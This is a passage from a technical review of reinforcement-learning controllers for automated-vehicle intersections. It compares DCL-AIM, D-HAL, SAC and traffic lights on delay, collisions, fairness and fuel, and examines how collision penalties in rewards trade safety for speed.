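The learning method is Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, the program moves the entry it has just used toward what actually happened:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$, set to 0.05 in these experiments, controls how far the entry moves. Separate sets of tables cover single cars in independent states and joint actions in coordinated states. A car's state includes the length of the queue in its lane, and cars from the same lane use and update the same table.

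The two sets must exchange values when a car passes from one kind of state to the other. A car that enters a conflict with $h$ cars in total counts $1/h$ of the joint state's value as its own future reward. When the cars leave the conflict, the update to the joint entry includes the sum of their individual values. When each car learned only from its own reward, without this exchange, training settled on a policy with more delay.

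The reward at each step is the negative of the delay that the cars picked up during it:

$$r_t=\sum_i\left(\frac{L_i}{V_m}-\Delta t\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the distance car $i$ covered, $V_m$ is the speed limit and $\Delta t$ is the half-second step. A car at the speed limit scores 0 and a stationary car scores −0.5. Over a whole trip the scores add up to minus the car's delay. The learner does not quite minimize total delay, however, because $\gamma$ is 0.9 per step, and delay ten seconds ahead therefore counts for only 12% as much as delay now.

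Training levelled off after about 5,000 simulated episodes. Reading a decision from the finished tables takes less than 10 milliseconds.

### Where the guarantee ends

Cars cannot collide inside the model. A car in an independent state has enough free road to stop, and no other car is about to use that road. In a coordinated state, the joint actions that would cause a conflict are unavailable. Safety in the model therefore doesn't depend on training. Even a policy that picked at random from the available actions would avoid collisions, though it would waste time.

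This assumes that every vehicle is a CAV that knows its exact position, shares it with the others without loss or delay, and carries out its chosen speed change exactly. These assumptions do not hold on real roads. A car at 7 m/s that starts to brake half a second late travels another 3.5 m, or four fine cells, and the eight desired cells include no allowance for that extra distance.

The formula for desired cells also assumes that time steps are close to zero, but the simulation used half-second steps. Suppose two cars on the fine grid drive at full speed toward the area where their paths cross, each with nine free cells before it. Their desired cells do not touch, so both drive on. One step later, each has five free cells left and needs eight to stop. A car that brakes now reaches the shared area after about one and a half steps, but the other car needs three and a half steps to clear it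 completely. They would collide unless the program also checks a step ahead. On the coarse grid, cars move only one cell per step, and Wu and colleagues treat even a single shared point as an overlap, which leaves one of the two cars room to stop. They report delays but no collision counts, so their results don't show whether cars collided on the fine grid.

DCL-AIM may also handle larger groups of cars poorly. *COOR-PLT* (2022), which introduces a later controller that moves cars in platoons, argues that DCL-AIM can coordinate only two individual cars because Q-learning does not suit complex traffic. DCL-AIM's update rules allow any number of cars in a conflict, but the joint table needs an entry for every combination of their positions, speeds and queues, so each additional car multiplies its size.

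### Tests against FCFS, the longest queue and a light

Wu and colleagues compared DCL-AIM with FCFS, LQF and a fixed-time light with Webster's timings. The major road carried twice as much traffic as the minor one, and twice as many cars went straight as turned. They simulated each traffic level 100 times. DCL-AIM had the lowest average delay at every level, and the fixed-time light had less delay than FCFS at some levels. Delay varied most from run to run under FCFS and relatively little under the light.

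The paper shows these results as curves and gives exact figures only for three scenarios with much heavier traffic. The table shows the total delay across all cars in seconds, averaged over 20 runs.

| Scenario | Nominal demand (vehicles/hour) | FCFS | LQF | DCL-AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane at 3,000 an hour, one lane on each other approach at 1,500 | 7,500 | 333.5 | 297.5 | 111.5 |
| Two lanes at 3,000, the other ten at 1,000 | 16,000 | 3,589.6 | 2,752.4 | 2,582.2 |
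| One lane on every approach at 3,000 | 12,000 | 3,585.2 | 3,036.4 | 2,542.1 |

The simulator added at most one car per lane in each half-second step, so a nominal demand of 3,000 cars an hour was actually about 2,450. That is still more than an ordinary lane can carry with a steady green light.

In the first scenario, where the crossing had spare capacity, DCL-AIM cut delay by two thirds compared with FCFS. If these runs lasted two minutes, like the one Wu and colleagues plot for the third scenario, the delay was about 0.5 seconds per car under DCL-AIM and 1.5 under FCFS. In the two crowded scenarios, DCL-AIM cut delay by less than 30% compared with FCFS, and by only 6% compared with LQF in the second. Choosing the order of crossing can save less time when every direction is full.

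The crowded scenarios leave out the traffic light, a serious gap because lights did best against FCFS in heavy traffic in the comparison by Yang's team. The light in the main comparison also had fixed timing and, as Wu and colleagues note, let at most two streams go at once. Outperforming it is therefore weak evidence that DCL-AIM would beat actuated signals or lights retimed for autonomous cars.

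The main comparison used the coarse grid, with cars shorter than 3.5 m that could brake or accelerate at 7 m/s², roughly the rate of an emergency stop. On the fine grid, with 4.5 m cars and half that acceleration, DCL-AIM again had the least delay. Wu and colleagues gave FCFS one advantage by setting its extra time buffer to zero.

### Penalties in the reward

In the same year, *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2019) relied on a penalty to prevent collisions. One central policy controls eight cars at an intersection with a single lane on each approach. Every tenth of a second, it receives each car's speed and distance from the middle of its path, and returns an acceleration for each car. The reward is −1 for every step, 10 for each car that gets through, 50 when all of them have, and −50 for a collision, which ends the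 run.

Before any car has crossed, a collision gives 180 less reward than getting every car through, and an extra second lowers the reward by 10. An extra second of caution therefore raises the expected reward only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than 10/180, or about 5.6 percentage points. This threshold is four times the one in the reward that Lifshits and colleagues used.

The trained policy cleared the crossing in 53 steps on average, or 5.3 seconds. VICS, an optimizer that replans the cars' movements at every step, took 241 steps, but it is a slow baseline because it tends to stop every car that conflicts with one already inside. VICS needed 1.6 seconds of computing per step, and up to 30 in the worst case, while the policy needed 4 milliseconds. Guan and colleagues averaged these figures over only ten runs and reported no collision rate. They state that they cannot prove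 the policy collision-free, even though it worked well in their experiments.

Later work has made the penalties more informative but has not eliminated collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* compares versions of a reward for a single learning car at three crossings not used in its training. The full version cut the share of runs with a collision from 42.5% to 19.6% in the lightest traffic and from 61.9% to 38.8% in the heaviest.

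Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, trained a second network to predict whether a car's recent actions would end in a collision, and added its prediction to the reward. Cars waited 50.81 seconds on average, compared with 199.26 under FCFS. About one collision occurred for every 1,000 cars that got through, which would be one an hour at 1,000 cars an hour, and none occurred under FCFS. The gap in waiting time overstates the delay needed to avoid collisions, because their version of FCFS gives the right of way to whichever car reaches the stop line first, which is much cruder than reserving tiles in advance.

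The predictor itself also made little difference to safety. In a separate test, the collision rate was 0.061% with it and 0.068% without it. A version of the predictor without the extra weight on recent actions had a rate of 0.076%, which was worse than using no predictor.

### Limits on the average

A penalty requires the designer to guess in advance how bad a collision should be. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on the result instead. As *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines it, the learner looks for the highest reward among policies that satisfy

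$$J_C(\pi)\le b$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, for example the number of safety violations in a run, and $b$ is the limit.

A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a price $\lambda$, and to adjust the price during training. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which trains a car at a crossing with lights, uses the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\alpha_\lambda\,(J_C-b)\right)$$

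While the average cost is above the limit, the penalty for a violation keeps rising. Once the cost is below the limit, the penalty falls, and the learner can give up some of the extra caution to gain speed.

The limit applies to an average over many runs. If $b$ is 0.01 collisions per run, the policy may collide once in every hundred runs and still satisfy the constraint, and nothing stops the car when it is about to collide. Training may also produce a policy that exceeds the limit, or one that meets it only in the simulated traffic. *Safe Efficient Policy Optimization Algorithm for Unsignalized Intersection Navigation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a limit on collision risk into training and reports low collision rates, which is the most such a limit is meant to achieve. *Constraint-Guided Behavior Transformer for Centralized Coordination* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues) reports that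 its constrained learner beat VICS on efficiency, safety and comfort.

### Checks on every action

A check at every step can protect individual runs as well as the average. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three designs:

- Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. DCL-AIM does this with joint actions.
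- Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, as SIGN-MAPPO does when it changes Go to Stop.
- Projection changes an unsafe action as little as possible to make it safe.

Their guarantees depend on what the check assumes about the other cars. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mask for intersections whose guarantee is only probabilistic because it relies on predictions of other vehicles' movements. A replacement check in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead assumes that the other car may brake or accelerate in any way at any time, and it allows for delayed information about that car. In simulations with two cars, it prevented every collision, but it overrode the policy for longer as the information got older.

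Xu and colleagues use projection. Their filter predicts what would happen if, after the proposed action, every car braked to a standstill along its route. Let $B$ be the smallest safety margin along that prediction, which covers the gaps between cars and to the edges of the lane. The filter accepts an action only if

$$B_{k+1}\ge(1-\lambda)\,B_k$$

where $k$ counts the steps. Here $\lambda$ is the share of the margin that the cars may use up in one step, not the price in the constrained method. If the action fails, the filter looks for the closest acceleration and steering that pass. If it finds none, the car brakes along its route. Braking always passes, because the previous step accepted only actions after which it would still be safe. Like the desired cells of DCL-AIM, this keeps enough room for every car to stop, but Xu and colleagues prove that a safe action always remains.

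They tested it on ten deliberately undertrained policies, at a roundabout and an unsignalized intersection modelled on real ones in Aachen, Germany.

| Check on the same ten policies | Collisions per km | Emergency fallbacks per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Safest filter that looks only one step ahead | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Replacement: brake whenever the check fails | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
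| Projection by Xu and colleagues | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The one-step filters failed because they detected some conflicts only when no permitted braking or steering could resolve them. The two safe methods had almost the same throughput, although replacement intervened far more abruptly. Both had higher throughput than the unfiltered policies, largely because cars that collided under those policies never reached their exits. However, making the projection filter more cautious by lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced its throughput from 1.20 to 1.02 cars a second.

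The study also used the same condition as a reward, which allows a direct comparison between a penalty and a check. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) had already turned a one-step safety condition into a reward at a simulated four-way intersection, where it worked better than penalties for short distances or imminent collisions. Without a filter, fully trained policies that used the longer look-ahead collided 0.05 times per km on the map they had trained on and 0.59 times per km on an unseen map. A standard penalty on imminent collisions resulted in 0.86 collisions per km on the training map. The filter prevented all collisions on both maps, even with much worse policies.

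Its guarantee covers only the simulated model, in which cars cooperate and communication is instant and reliable. It also holds only at the moments when the filter checks, ten times a second. At the simulated limit of 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m between checks, while the required gap between cars is 10 cm. A position error that would hardly matter to a human driver could use up that gap.

Xu and colleagues also replayed the traffic of 1,264 human drivers at the roundabout with filtered policies in their place. The median trip fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were no collisions. Most of the saving came from entering in front of approaching cars. Human drivers entered half the time when the next car was 3.9 seconds away. The policies entered that often when it was 1.4 seconds away, which sometimes forced it to brake. The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk, the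 rate at which acceleration changes.

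## Eight controllers at three traffic volumes: the D-HAL study

DCL-AIM removes colliding actions before the learner can choose them, while most other learned controllers only lose reward when cars collide. In their 2023 D-HAL study, Li and colleagues tested both kinds on the same traffic, alongside traffic lights and first-come-first-served rules. They report five measures for eight controllers at three volumes. Two of the learned controllers got cars across in about 8 seconds and almost never made them stop, but at the highest volume more than a quarter of the cars did not get across.

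### Learning without a reward

The study's main purpose was to introduce D-HAL (distributed hierarchical adversarial learning), a controller trained without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues argue that a reward is a poor training signal at a busy crossing because each conflicting car rules out a different range of accelerations. This leaves only narrow ranges of good accelerations, which shift whenever another car changes speed.

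D-HAL instead learns from labels that a program can compute at every step. The program keeps a table with a row for each conflict point and a column for each time step, and enters every car in the cells it would occupy at its current speed. If two cars share a cell, fixed rules give one of them priority:

- If the conflict is new, the car that would have passed the point first a step earlier keeps its place.
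- If the conflict already existed and the cars come from neighbouring roads, the car on the right goes first.
- If it already existed and they come from opposite roads, the car going straight goes first.

Networks called discriminators learn to predict the outcome from a car's situation and its acceleration. Let $Y$ be the predicted chance that the car has to yield, $P$ the chance that another car has to yield to it, and $C$ the chance that its trip ends in a collision. Training then adjusts the network that chooses the acceleration $a$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

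$$\ell=\beta\,(1-P)(1-Y)(a_{\max}-a)+(1-\beta)\,C\,\big[P\,(a_{\max}-a)+Y\,(a-a_{\min})\big]$$

The first part pushes a car without conflicts to accelerate. The second pushes a car with priority to accelerate and a car without it to brake, more strongly when a collision looks likely. If a car has to yield to one vehicle and has priority over another, the pushes to brake and to accelerate roughly cancel. The weight $\beta$ falls as the car nears the stop line, so avoiding conflicts counts for more there.

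Several fixed rules limit what the network can do. A car without conflicts holds its speed if it is already moving fast enough. A mask blocks any action that would create a new conflict in the table. A car may enter the crossing only if the table shows a free path at constant speed, and otherwise it waits. These rules serve much the same purpose as DCL-AIM's constraint. Li and colleagues report no version of D-HAL without them, so the results don't show how much of its safety comes from learning. Li and colleagues also don't say whether the other learners had to pass the same check before entering. The other learners probably didn't, because a working check would have prevented most of their collisions.

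### The test

The simulated crossing joins four roads, each with one incoming lane for left turns, one for going straight and one for right turns. Cars appear 200 m before the stop line, and the controller takes over at 100 m. The speed limit is 15 m/s. Each test lasts 10,000 seconds. Arrivals are random, differ between directions and change over time.

The low volume is 5,400 vehicles an hour and the medium volume is 7,200. The paper gives the high volume as "900veh/h", almost certainly a misprint for 9,000. The three volumes would then rise in equal steps, and 9,000 is within the range of 6,000 to 9,600 vehicles an hour that D-HAL trained on.

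Li and colleagues compared D-HAL with seven other controllers:

- **Two traffic lights.** One has fixed timing, with a cycle of 60 seconds at low volume, 90 at medium and 120 at high. The other gives green to the longest queue (LQF).
- **Two first-come-first-served rules.** Plain FCFS ranks individual cars. The platoon version lets up to eight cars that are close together cross on the leader's priority.
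- **Three reinforcement learners.** SAC (soft actor-critic) earns a bonus during training for keeping its actions varied, which makes it explore more. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) uses two estimates of future reward to avoid being too optimistic. The third is DCL-AIM.

The three reinforcement learners trained for 8 million steps and D-HAL for 3.3 million.

### Fast crossings and missing cars

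Each cell gives the results at low, medium and high volume, in that order.

| Controller | Passing ratio (%) | Stop ratio (%) | Average travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time light | 100 / 100 / 100 | 92.4 / 98.8 / 99.8 | 31.12 / 47.03 / 54.03 |
| LQF light | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97.3 / 99.2 / 100 | 13.25 / 14.61 / 24.26 |
| FCFS | 100 / 100 / 100 | 84.7 / 93.5 / 98.2 | 46.63 / 53.22 / 69.84 |
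| FCFS with platoons | 100 / 100 / 100 | 79.5 / 89.3 / 99.2 | 27.68 / 37.60 / 63.29 |
| TD3 | 88.6 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 2.3 / 3.4 / 3.7 | 8.26 / 8.30 / 8.40 |
| SAC | 89.1 / 82.0 / 72.4 | 2.4 / 3.0 / 2.9 | 8.08 / 8.11 / 8.08 |
| DCL-AIM | 100 / 100 / 100 | 4.6 / 5.3 / 22.6 | 12.51 / 13.59 / 26.95 |
| D-HAL | 100 / 100 / 100 | 2.7 / 4.5 / 16.5 | 9.13 / 9.31 / 15.28 |

SAC has the shortest travel time of any controller at every volume. At low volume its cars take 8.08 seconds, against 12.51 for DCL-AIM, and about half as many of them stop. But only 89.1% of its cars get through, while all of DCL-AIM's do. At high volume SAC's travel time is still 8.08 seconds, but only 72.4% of its cars get through.

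SAC's travel time is suspicious because it didn't change when traffic grew by two thirds. The approach alone takes 6.7 seconds at the speed limit, which leaves about 1.4 seconds for the crossing and any slowing down, so SAC's cars drove almost as if the road were empty.

Among the controllers that got every car through, D-HAL was the fastest at all three volumes, with travel times 27.0%, 31.5% and 43.3% shorter than DCL-AIM's. DCL-AIM was only slightly faster than the LQF light at low and medium volume. At high volume it was 2.7 seconds slower, a difference within the spread between results. The high-volume LQF figure may also be wrong, because the paper gives 24.26 seconds for both the average travel time and the standard deviation, which looks like a copying error.

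### Where the missing cars went

The study's results table has no column for collisions. A car that lowers the passing ratio may have crashed, got stuck or still been on its way when the test ended.

Cars still in the controlled area when a test ends probably don't explain passing ratios below 100%. Under FCFS at low volume, 1.5 cars arrive each second and spend 46.63 seconds in the controlled area, so about 70 are there at any moment. That is 0.5% of the 15,000 cars in a test, but FCFS still has a passing ratio of 100.0%, so unfinished trips evidently don't count against a controller.

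Queues at the line can't explain the gap either. Only 2.4% of SAC's cars stopped before the line at low volume, so at least 8.5% of all cars neither stopped there nor got through. At high volume, that share was at least 24.7%. Some cars may have blocked each other inside the crossing, but then the cars behind them would have had to stop. Most of the missing cars therefore probably collided.

A year earlier, the same group counted collisions in *HARL* (Li, Wu and He, 2022), which tested a related controller at a crossing with eight incoming lanes, again with SAC as a baseline. SAC had 185 collisions an hour at 450 vehicles per lane, 688 at 900 and 996 at 1,200. If each collision involved two cars, 10%, 19% and 21% of the cars collided. In the D-HAL study, 10.9%, 18.0% and 27.6% of SAC's cars failed to get through. The figures are close, although the layouts differ and *HARL* describes 80%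 of its vehicles as human-driven.

The passing ratio may still understate the danger, because some cars that collided may count as having passed. Both studies used SUMO, which by default lets the following car in a collision continue its trip, and Li and colleagues don't report whether they changed this setting.

*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found generally higher collision rates in heavier traffic. It simulated a road network shared by human-driven vehicles and vehicles with learned controllers, and compared 5,911 vehicles with 7,897.

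### Charging for the cars that failed

The average travel times for SAC and TD3 leave out the cars that never got through. One way to correct this is to ask how many seconds each failed car would have to cost before SAC lost its lead. If $p$ is SAC's passing ratio, $T$ its average travel time and $T'$ the average of a controller that gets everyone through, the break-even charge $x$ satisfies

$$p\,T+(1-p)\,x=T' \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{T'-p\,T}{1-p}$$

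At low volume, compared with DCL-AIM, this is (12.51 − 0.891 × 8.08)/0.109, or about 49 seconds.

| Volume | Charge that erases SAC's lead over DCL-AIM | Charge that erases its lead over D-HAL |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 s | 18 s |
| Medium | 39 s | 15 s |
| High | 76 s | 34 s |

These are small time penalties for a crash. At low volume, 49 seconds is about the average time a car took to get through under FCFS. The penalty needed to erase SAC's lead over DCL-AIM is highest at high volume because DCL-AIM becomes slow there, even though SAC crashes far more cars.

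Averaging over successful trips is normal practice in robotics. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) computes navigation time "only over successful episodes", although it averages path length over all episodes. *TASC* (November 2026), a study of service robots among pedestrians, also averages time over successful trips only, but it lists success, collisions with people, collisions with walls and time-outs separately, so readers can see what the average leaves out.

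Other studies combine success and efficiency in one score. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) uses a navigation score that depends on both completion and time. *GaussFly* (2026), on drone flight, reports success weighted by path length, which scores a failed trip as zero and a successful trip as the shortest distance divided by the distance travelled.

A combined score would not have solved the problem here. Suppose a failed car scores zero and a successful one scores 8 seconds, roughly the time on an empty road, divided by its travel time. Using the averages, SAC and D-HAL both score 0.88 at low volume, and DCL-AIM scores 0.64. At high volume SAC scores 0.72, D-HAL 0.52 and DCL-AIM 0.30. SAC wins by a wide margin there even though more than a quarter of its cars fail, because a crash can't score worse than zero and a safe trip of 27 seconds scores only 0.30. Any combined score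 sets some penalty for collisions, and the penalty in this one is very low.

### The price of a collision in the reward

The reward used to train SAC, TD3 and DCL-AIM also includes a fixed penalty for a collision. It gives +100 for a safe crossing, −100 for a collision, and −0.2 for each step before either outcome, or −1 if the table shows a potential conflict at that step.

Suppose a car can go now with a collision probability $p$, or wait $n$ more steps and then cross safely. Each step of waiting costs $c$. Ignoring discounting, and leaving out the costs common to both choices, going now is worth $100(1-p)-100p=100-200p$ and waiting is worth $100-cn$. The two are equal when

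$$p=\frac{c\,n}{200}$$

If a step is the 0.2 seconds between a car's decisions, saving 10 seconds saves 50 steps. That offsets an increase in collision risk of up to 5 percentage points when no conflict is imminent, and up to 25 points when one is. If the penalty instead applies at every 0.1-second simulation step, these limits double to 10 and 50 points.

When there was a potential conflict, waiting 40 seconds reduced a car's reward by 200 points, as much as the difference between a safe crossing and a crash. A car that expected to wait longer would therefore get a higher reward by crashing immediately. FCFS cars took longer than 40 seconds on average at all three volumes.

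Discounting makes the reward more tolerant still. Li and colleagues don't give the discount factor for their reinforcement learners, but *HARL* used $\gamma=0.99$ with the same 0.2-second step. A reward of 100 that arrives 50 steps later is then worth only 60.5 now. Waiting also postpones the penalty for each later step, and the break-even probability becomes

$$p=\frac{(1-\gamma^{n})\left(100+\dfrac{c}{1-\gamma}\right)}{200}$$

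For 10 seconds, this gives an accepted risk of 24% without a looming conflict and 39% with one. Without a looming conflict, the penalty for waiting gives only 5% on its own, so most of the accepted risk comes from the discount. With a looming conflict, the penalty alone gives 25% and the discount adds about 14 points.

SAC's collisions may be consistent with its reward. At high volume, SAC is 18.87 seconds, or 94 steps, faster than DCL-AIM. Without discounting, saving that much time would offset the penalty for a collision rate of between 9% and 47%, depending on how often cars face an imminent conflict. SAC's collision rate was 27.6% and DCL-AIM's was zero, so the reward would rate SAC higher if its cars faced conflicts for around half of their steps.

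SAC is 1.05 seconds faster than D-HAL at low volume and 7.2 seconds faster at high volume. Under SAC's reward, those time savings justify collision rates of at most 2.6% and 18%. D-HAL would score higher than SAC on that reward at every volume, although it never trained on it. SAC's collisions therefore come at least partly from failing to find a better policy. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the constantly changing behaviour of the other learning cars. SAC's reward swung widely before settling at an average of about 25 per car.

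In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of test to published driving rewards, comparing a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could analyse scored the crash higher. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States does and still be acceptable.

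The usual argument for mild penalties is that a car collides so often early in training that a severe penalty can teach it to stay still, after which it learns nothing more. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. They also treat a missing discount factor or step length as a warning sign, because without these a reader can't work out what risk the reward makes worthwhile, which is why the thresholds for SAC range from 5% to 50%.

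Another weakness of a fixed penalty is that it scores a near-collision the same as safe driving, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The extra loss for a potential conflict partly fixes this, but it also makes the penalty for waiting near other cars five times as large, and that is where a car most needs to wait.

Speed and safety conflict less sharply in some later controllers. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* describes a controller in which a learner suggests speeds to an optimizer that replans the car's movement at every step. The controller's success rate at intersections was 16.2% higher than that of a plain reinforcement learner, and its collision rate was 26.3% lower. Lifshits and colleagues report a learned controller with the lowest travel time in their comparison and no collisions in testing.

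### Why safe controllers stop more cars

Stop ratios rose with traffic volume for every controller that got all its cars through. DCL-AIM's rose from 4.6% to 22.6%, and D-HAL's from 2.7% to 16.5%. SAC and TD3 never had stop ratios above 4%.

A safe controller has to find each car a time when its whole path is clear. In light traffic it can usually do this by slightly changing the car's speed on the approach. As traffic grows, the clear times become shorter and further apart, until no speed will bring some cars to the line when their paths are clear, and those cars must stop. The increase is steep between medium and high volume because a stopped car blocks the cars behind it and needs a longer gap, since it takes longer to cross from a standstill.

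As traffic grew, the share of SAC's cars that stopped hardly changed, but more of them failed to get across. These failures also left the crossing emptier for the remaining cars. If the high volume is 9,000 vehicles an hour, only about 6,500 of SAC's cars got across each hour, fewer than the 7,200 that D-HAL carried at medium volume with 4.5% stopping. If no SAC car both stopped and failed to get across, 30.5% did one or the other, compared with 16.5% for D-HAL.

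D-HAL's cars developed patterns that help explain its relatively low stop ratio. In heavy traffic they formed groups, though no rule required it, and widened the gaps within each group so that crossing cars could pass through. Left-turning cars crossed regularly, three or four per cycle. Lu and colleagues' optimizer also arranged cars into groups that took turns, but its groups shared the crossing less.

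A stop ratio counts a one-second halt the same as a two-minute wait. The LQF light stopped 97.3% of cars at low volume, more than the fixed-time light's 92.4%, yet its average travel time was less than half as long. Braking from 15 m/s to a standstill and speeding up again, both at 4 m/s², adds 3.75 seconds to a trip without any wait. An almost unimpeded trip takes about 8.1 seconds, so LQF's average of 13.25 seconds includes only about 1.4 seconds of standing per car. To keep waits that short in traffic this heavy, a light would have to switch between directions much faster than real ones do. Li and colleagues give no minimum green or changeover time for the LQF light.

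### Fairness

Li and colleagues measure fairness by the standard deviation of travel time, so a low number means cars had similar travel times. Fuel use is the average per vehicle. The cells again run from low to high traffic volume.

| Controller | Standard deviation of travel time (s) | Fuel (mL per vehicle) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time light | 24.69 / 56.83 / 66.29 | 39.61 / 42.37 / 47.93 |
| LQF light | 16.76 / 18.72 / 24.26 | 21.23 / 29.11 / 40.92 |
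| FCFS | 43.12 / 36.88 / 74.81 | 43.35 / 62.23 / 55.03 |
| FCFS with platoons | 26.70 / 33.62 / 43.50 | 32.74 / 59.12 / 52.13 |
| TD3 | 3.68 / 3.92 / 4.03 | 65.37 / 62.56 / 61.65 |
| SAC | 3.51 / 3.65 / 3.61 | 59.17 / 57.19 / 56.32 |
| DCL-AIM | 5.92 / 5.88 / 7.02 | 49.60 / 52.63 / 54.83 |
| D-HAL | 3.24 / 3.31 / 3.60 | 46.79 / 45.46 / 45.43 |

FCFS has the worst score at low and high volume, which is surprising for a rule meant to be fair. Li and colleagues explain that it wastes capacity when consecutive cars in the order have conflicting paths, so waits vary a lot with the traffic at the time, even though no car jumps the queue.

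*Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (2025) describes fairness measures based on crossing order. One counts reversals, in which cars cross in a different order than they arrived. Letting one car go out of turn can release a tightly packed group behind it, so a strict ban on reversals can add delay.

*Platoon Forming Algorithms for Intelligent Street Intersections* (2019) measures order as

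$$F=\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{ahead}}]}{\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{total}}]}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of cars waiting when a new car arrives and $N_{\text{ahead}}$ is the number of those that cross before it. Strict first come, first served gives $F=1$. In the simulations, low average delay tended to go with low fairness. A rule that empties one queue before it turns to the next scored worst, though still above 75%. By this measure FCFS would probably have come first in the D-HAL study.

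SAC's low standard deviation, like its travel time, is misleading because it leaves out the cars that failed. If each failed car at low volume counts as a 49-second trip, SAC's average equals DCL-AIM's, but its standard deviation rises from 3.5 to about 13 seconds, more than twice DCL-AIM's 5.92. Even this understates the inequality, because a collision is far worse than a 49-second trip.

Even with every car included, the standard deviation doesn't show which cars wait. Traffic in the D-HAL tests was uneven, and a controller could keep the standard deviation modest by making the same quiet side road wait every time. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), a study of traffic lights along main roads, reports the longest delay and the Gini coefficient of delay, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all delays are equal. It also compares cars from the main road with cars from side roads. *Fair and Safe* (2025)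 lists the standard deviation of delay as a measure of efficiency and uses "fairness" only for how evenly an intersection controller shares control among vehicles.

### Fuel

At low volume, the fastest learned controllers used the most fuel. Cars used an average of 59.17 mL each under SAC and 21.23 mL under the LQF light, even though nearly every car stopped at the light. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated braking and accelerating as the learned controllers adjust the cars' arrival times. The lights' fuel advantage shrank as traffic grew, and at high volume D-HAL used slightly less fuel than the fixed-time light.

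*HARL* found the opposite ranking. SAC used the least fuel at every volume, between 8 and 9 mL per vehicle, and LQF used between 20 and 26. The LQF figures at low volume are almost the same in both studies, 19.81 and 21.23 mL, so the difference comes mainly from the learned controller. One likely cause is that *HARL* limited acceleration to 2.5 m/s², while the D-HAL study allowed 4 m/s². The two studies may also count fuel over different parts of the trip. Neither included fuel in its reward, so how smoothly a car drives is a side effect of the other settings, and the fuel figures are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

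### How busy is "low"?

Even the lowest volume in the study, 5,400 vehicles an hour, is heavy traffic. Divided evenly among the four roads, it is 1,350 on each. *10.3.4.1 Service Volumes*, a page in the Texas Department of Transportation's manual, gives rule-of-thumb capacities for intersections with traffic lights. These capacities are for the sum of the volumes on the busier road in each opposing pair, which here is 2,700. For crossings with left-turn lanes on both roads, the page lists 1,500 where the main road has two lanes going straight and the side road has one, and 2,800 for the largest layout, with four and three. The simulated crossing has one straight lane on each road.

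These capacities are for human drivers, and automated cars can follow each other more closely. Still, the study has no results for the light traffic in which FCFS has its largest advantage over traffic signals. The study's low volume is also below D-HAL's training range, so D-HAL's good result there is somewhat more impressive.

A traffic light could easily be overloaded at the high volume. If the light has separate phases for straight and left-turning traffic on each pair of roads, and a lane can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour on steady green, even the low volume would use all of the light's green time when spread evenly over the lanes. The FHWA's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* treats a volume-to-capacity ratio above 1.0 as oversaturated and says that stops and delay are suitable measures below that level. For oversaturated intersections it lists other measures, such as queue length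 and the number of cycles that fail to clear the queue, neither of which the D-HAL study reports.

The study's travel times leave out some of the delay caused by overload, because counting starts 100 m before the line. That stretch holds about 13 queued cars per lane, if each car and the gap in front of it take up 7.5 m, and time spent queuing further back is not counted. *HARL* started counting at only 30 m, which leaves room for four cars, and its measured times for a fixed-time light fell as traffic grew, from 46.97 seconds at low volume to 35.44 at medium and 33.79 at high. The light itself didn't change, so more of the waiting probably took place further back. The same effect could make the slowest controllers in the D-HAL study look better than they were.

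### Weak lights and a weak FCFS

Li and colleagues set the fixed-time light's cycles at 60, 90 and 120 seconds and don't say how they chose them. FHWA recommends starting from a minimum cycle, such as the one from Webster's formula, and evaluating longer ones, typically in steps of two seconds. Yang and colleagues' tuned light delayed cars by an average of 14.1 seconds at 14,400 vehicles an hour, on a crossing that also had twelve incoming lanes and a limit of 15 m/s. The D-HAL study's light added about 23 seconds to an 8-second trip at 5,400 vehicles an hour. Part of the difference is that Yang and colleagues left out right turns and let automated cars follow closely, but a light tuned the same way in the D-HAL study would probably have been much harder to beat.

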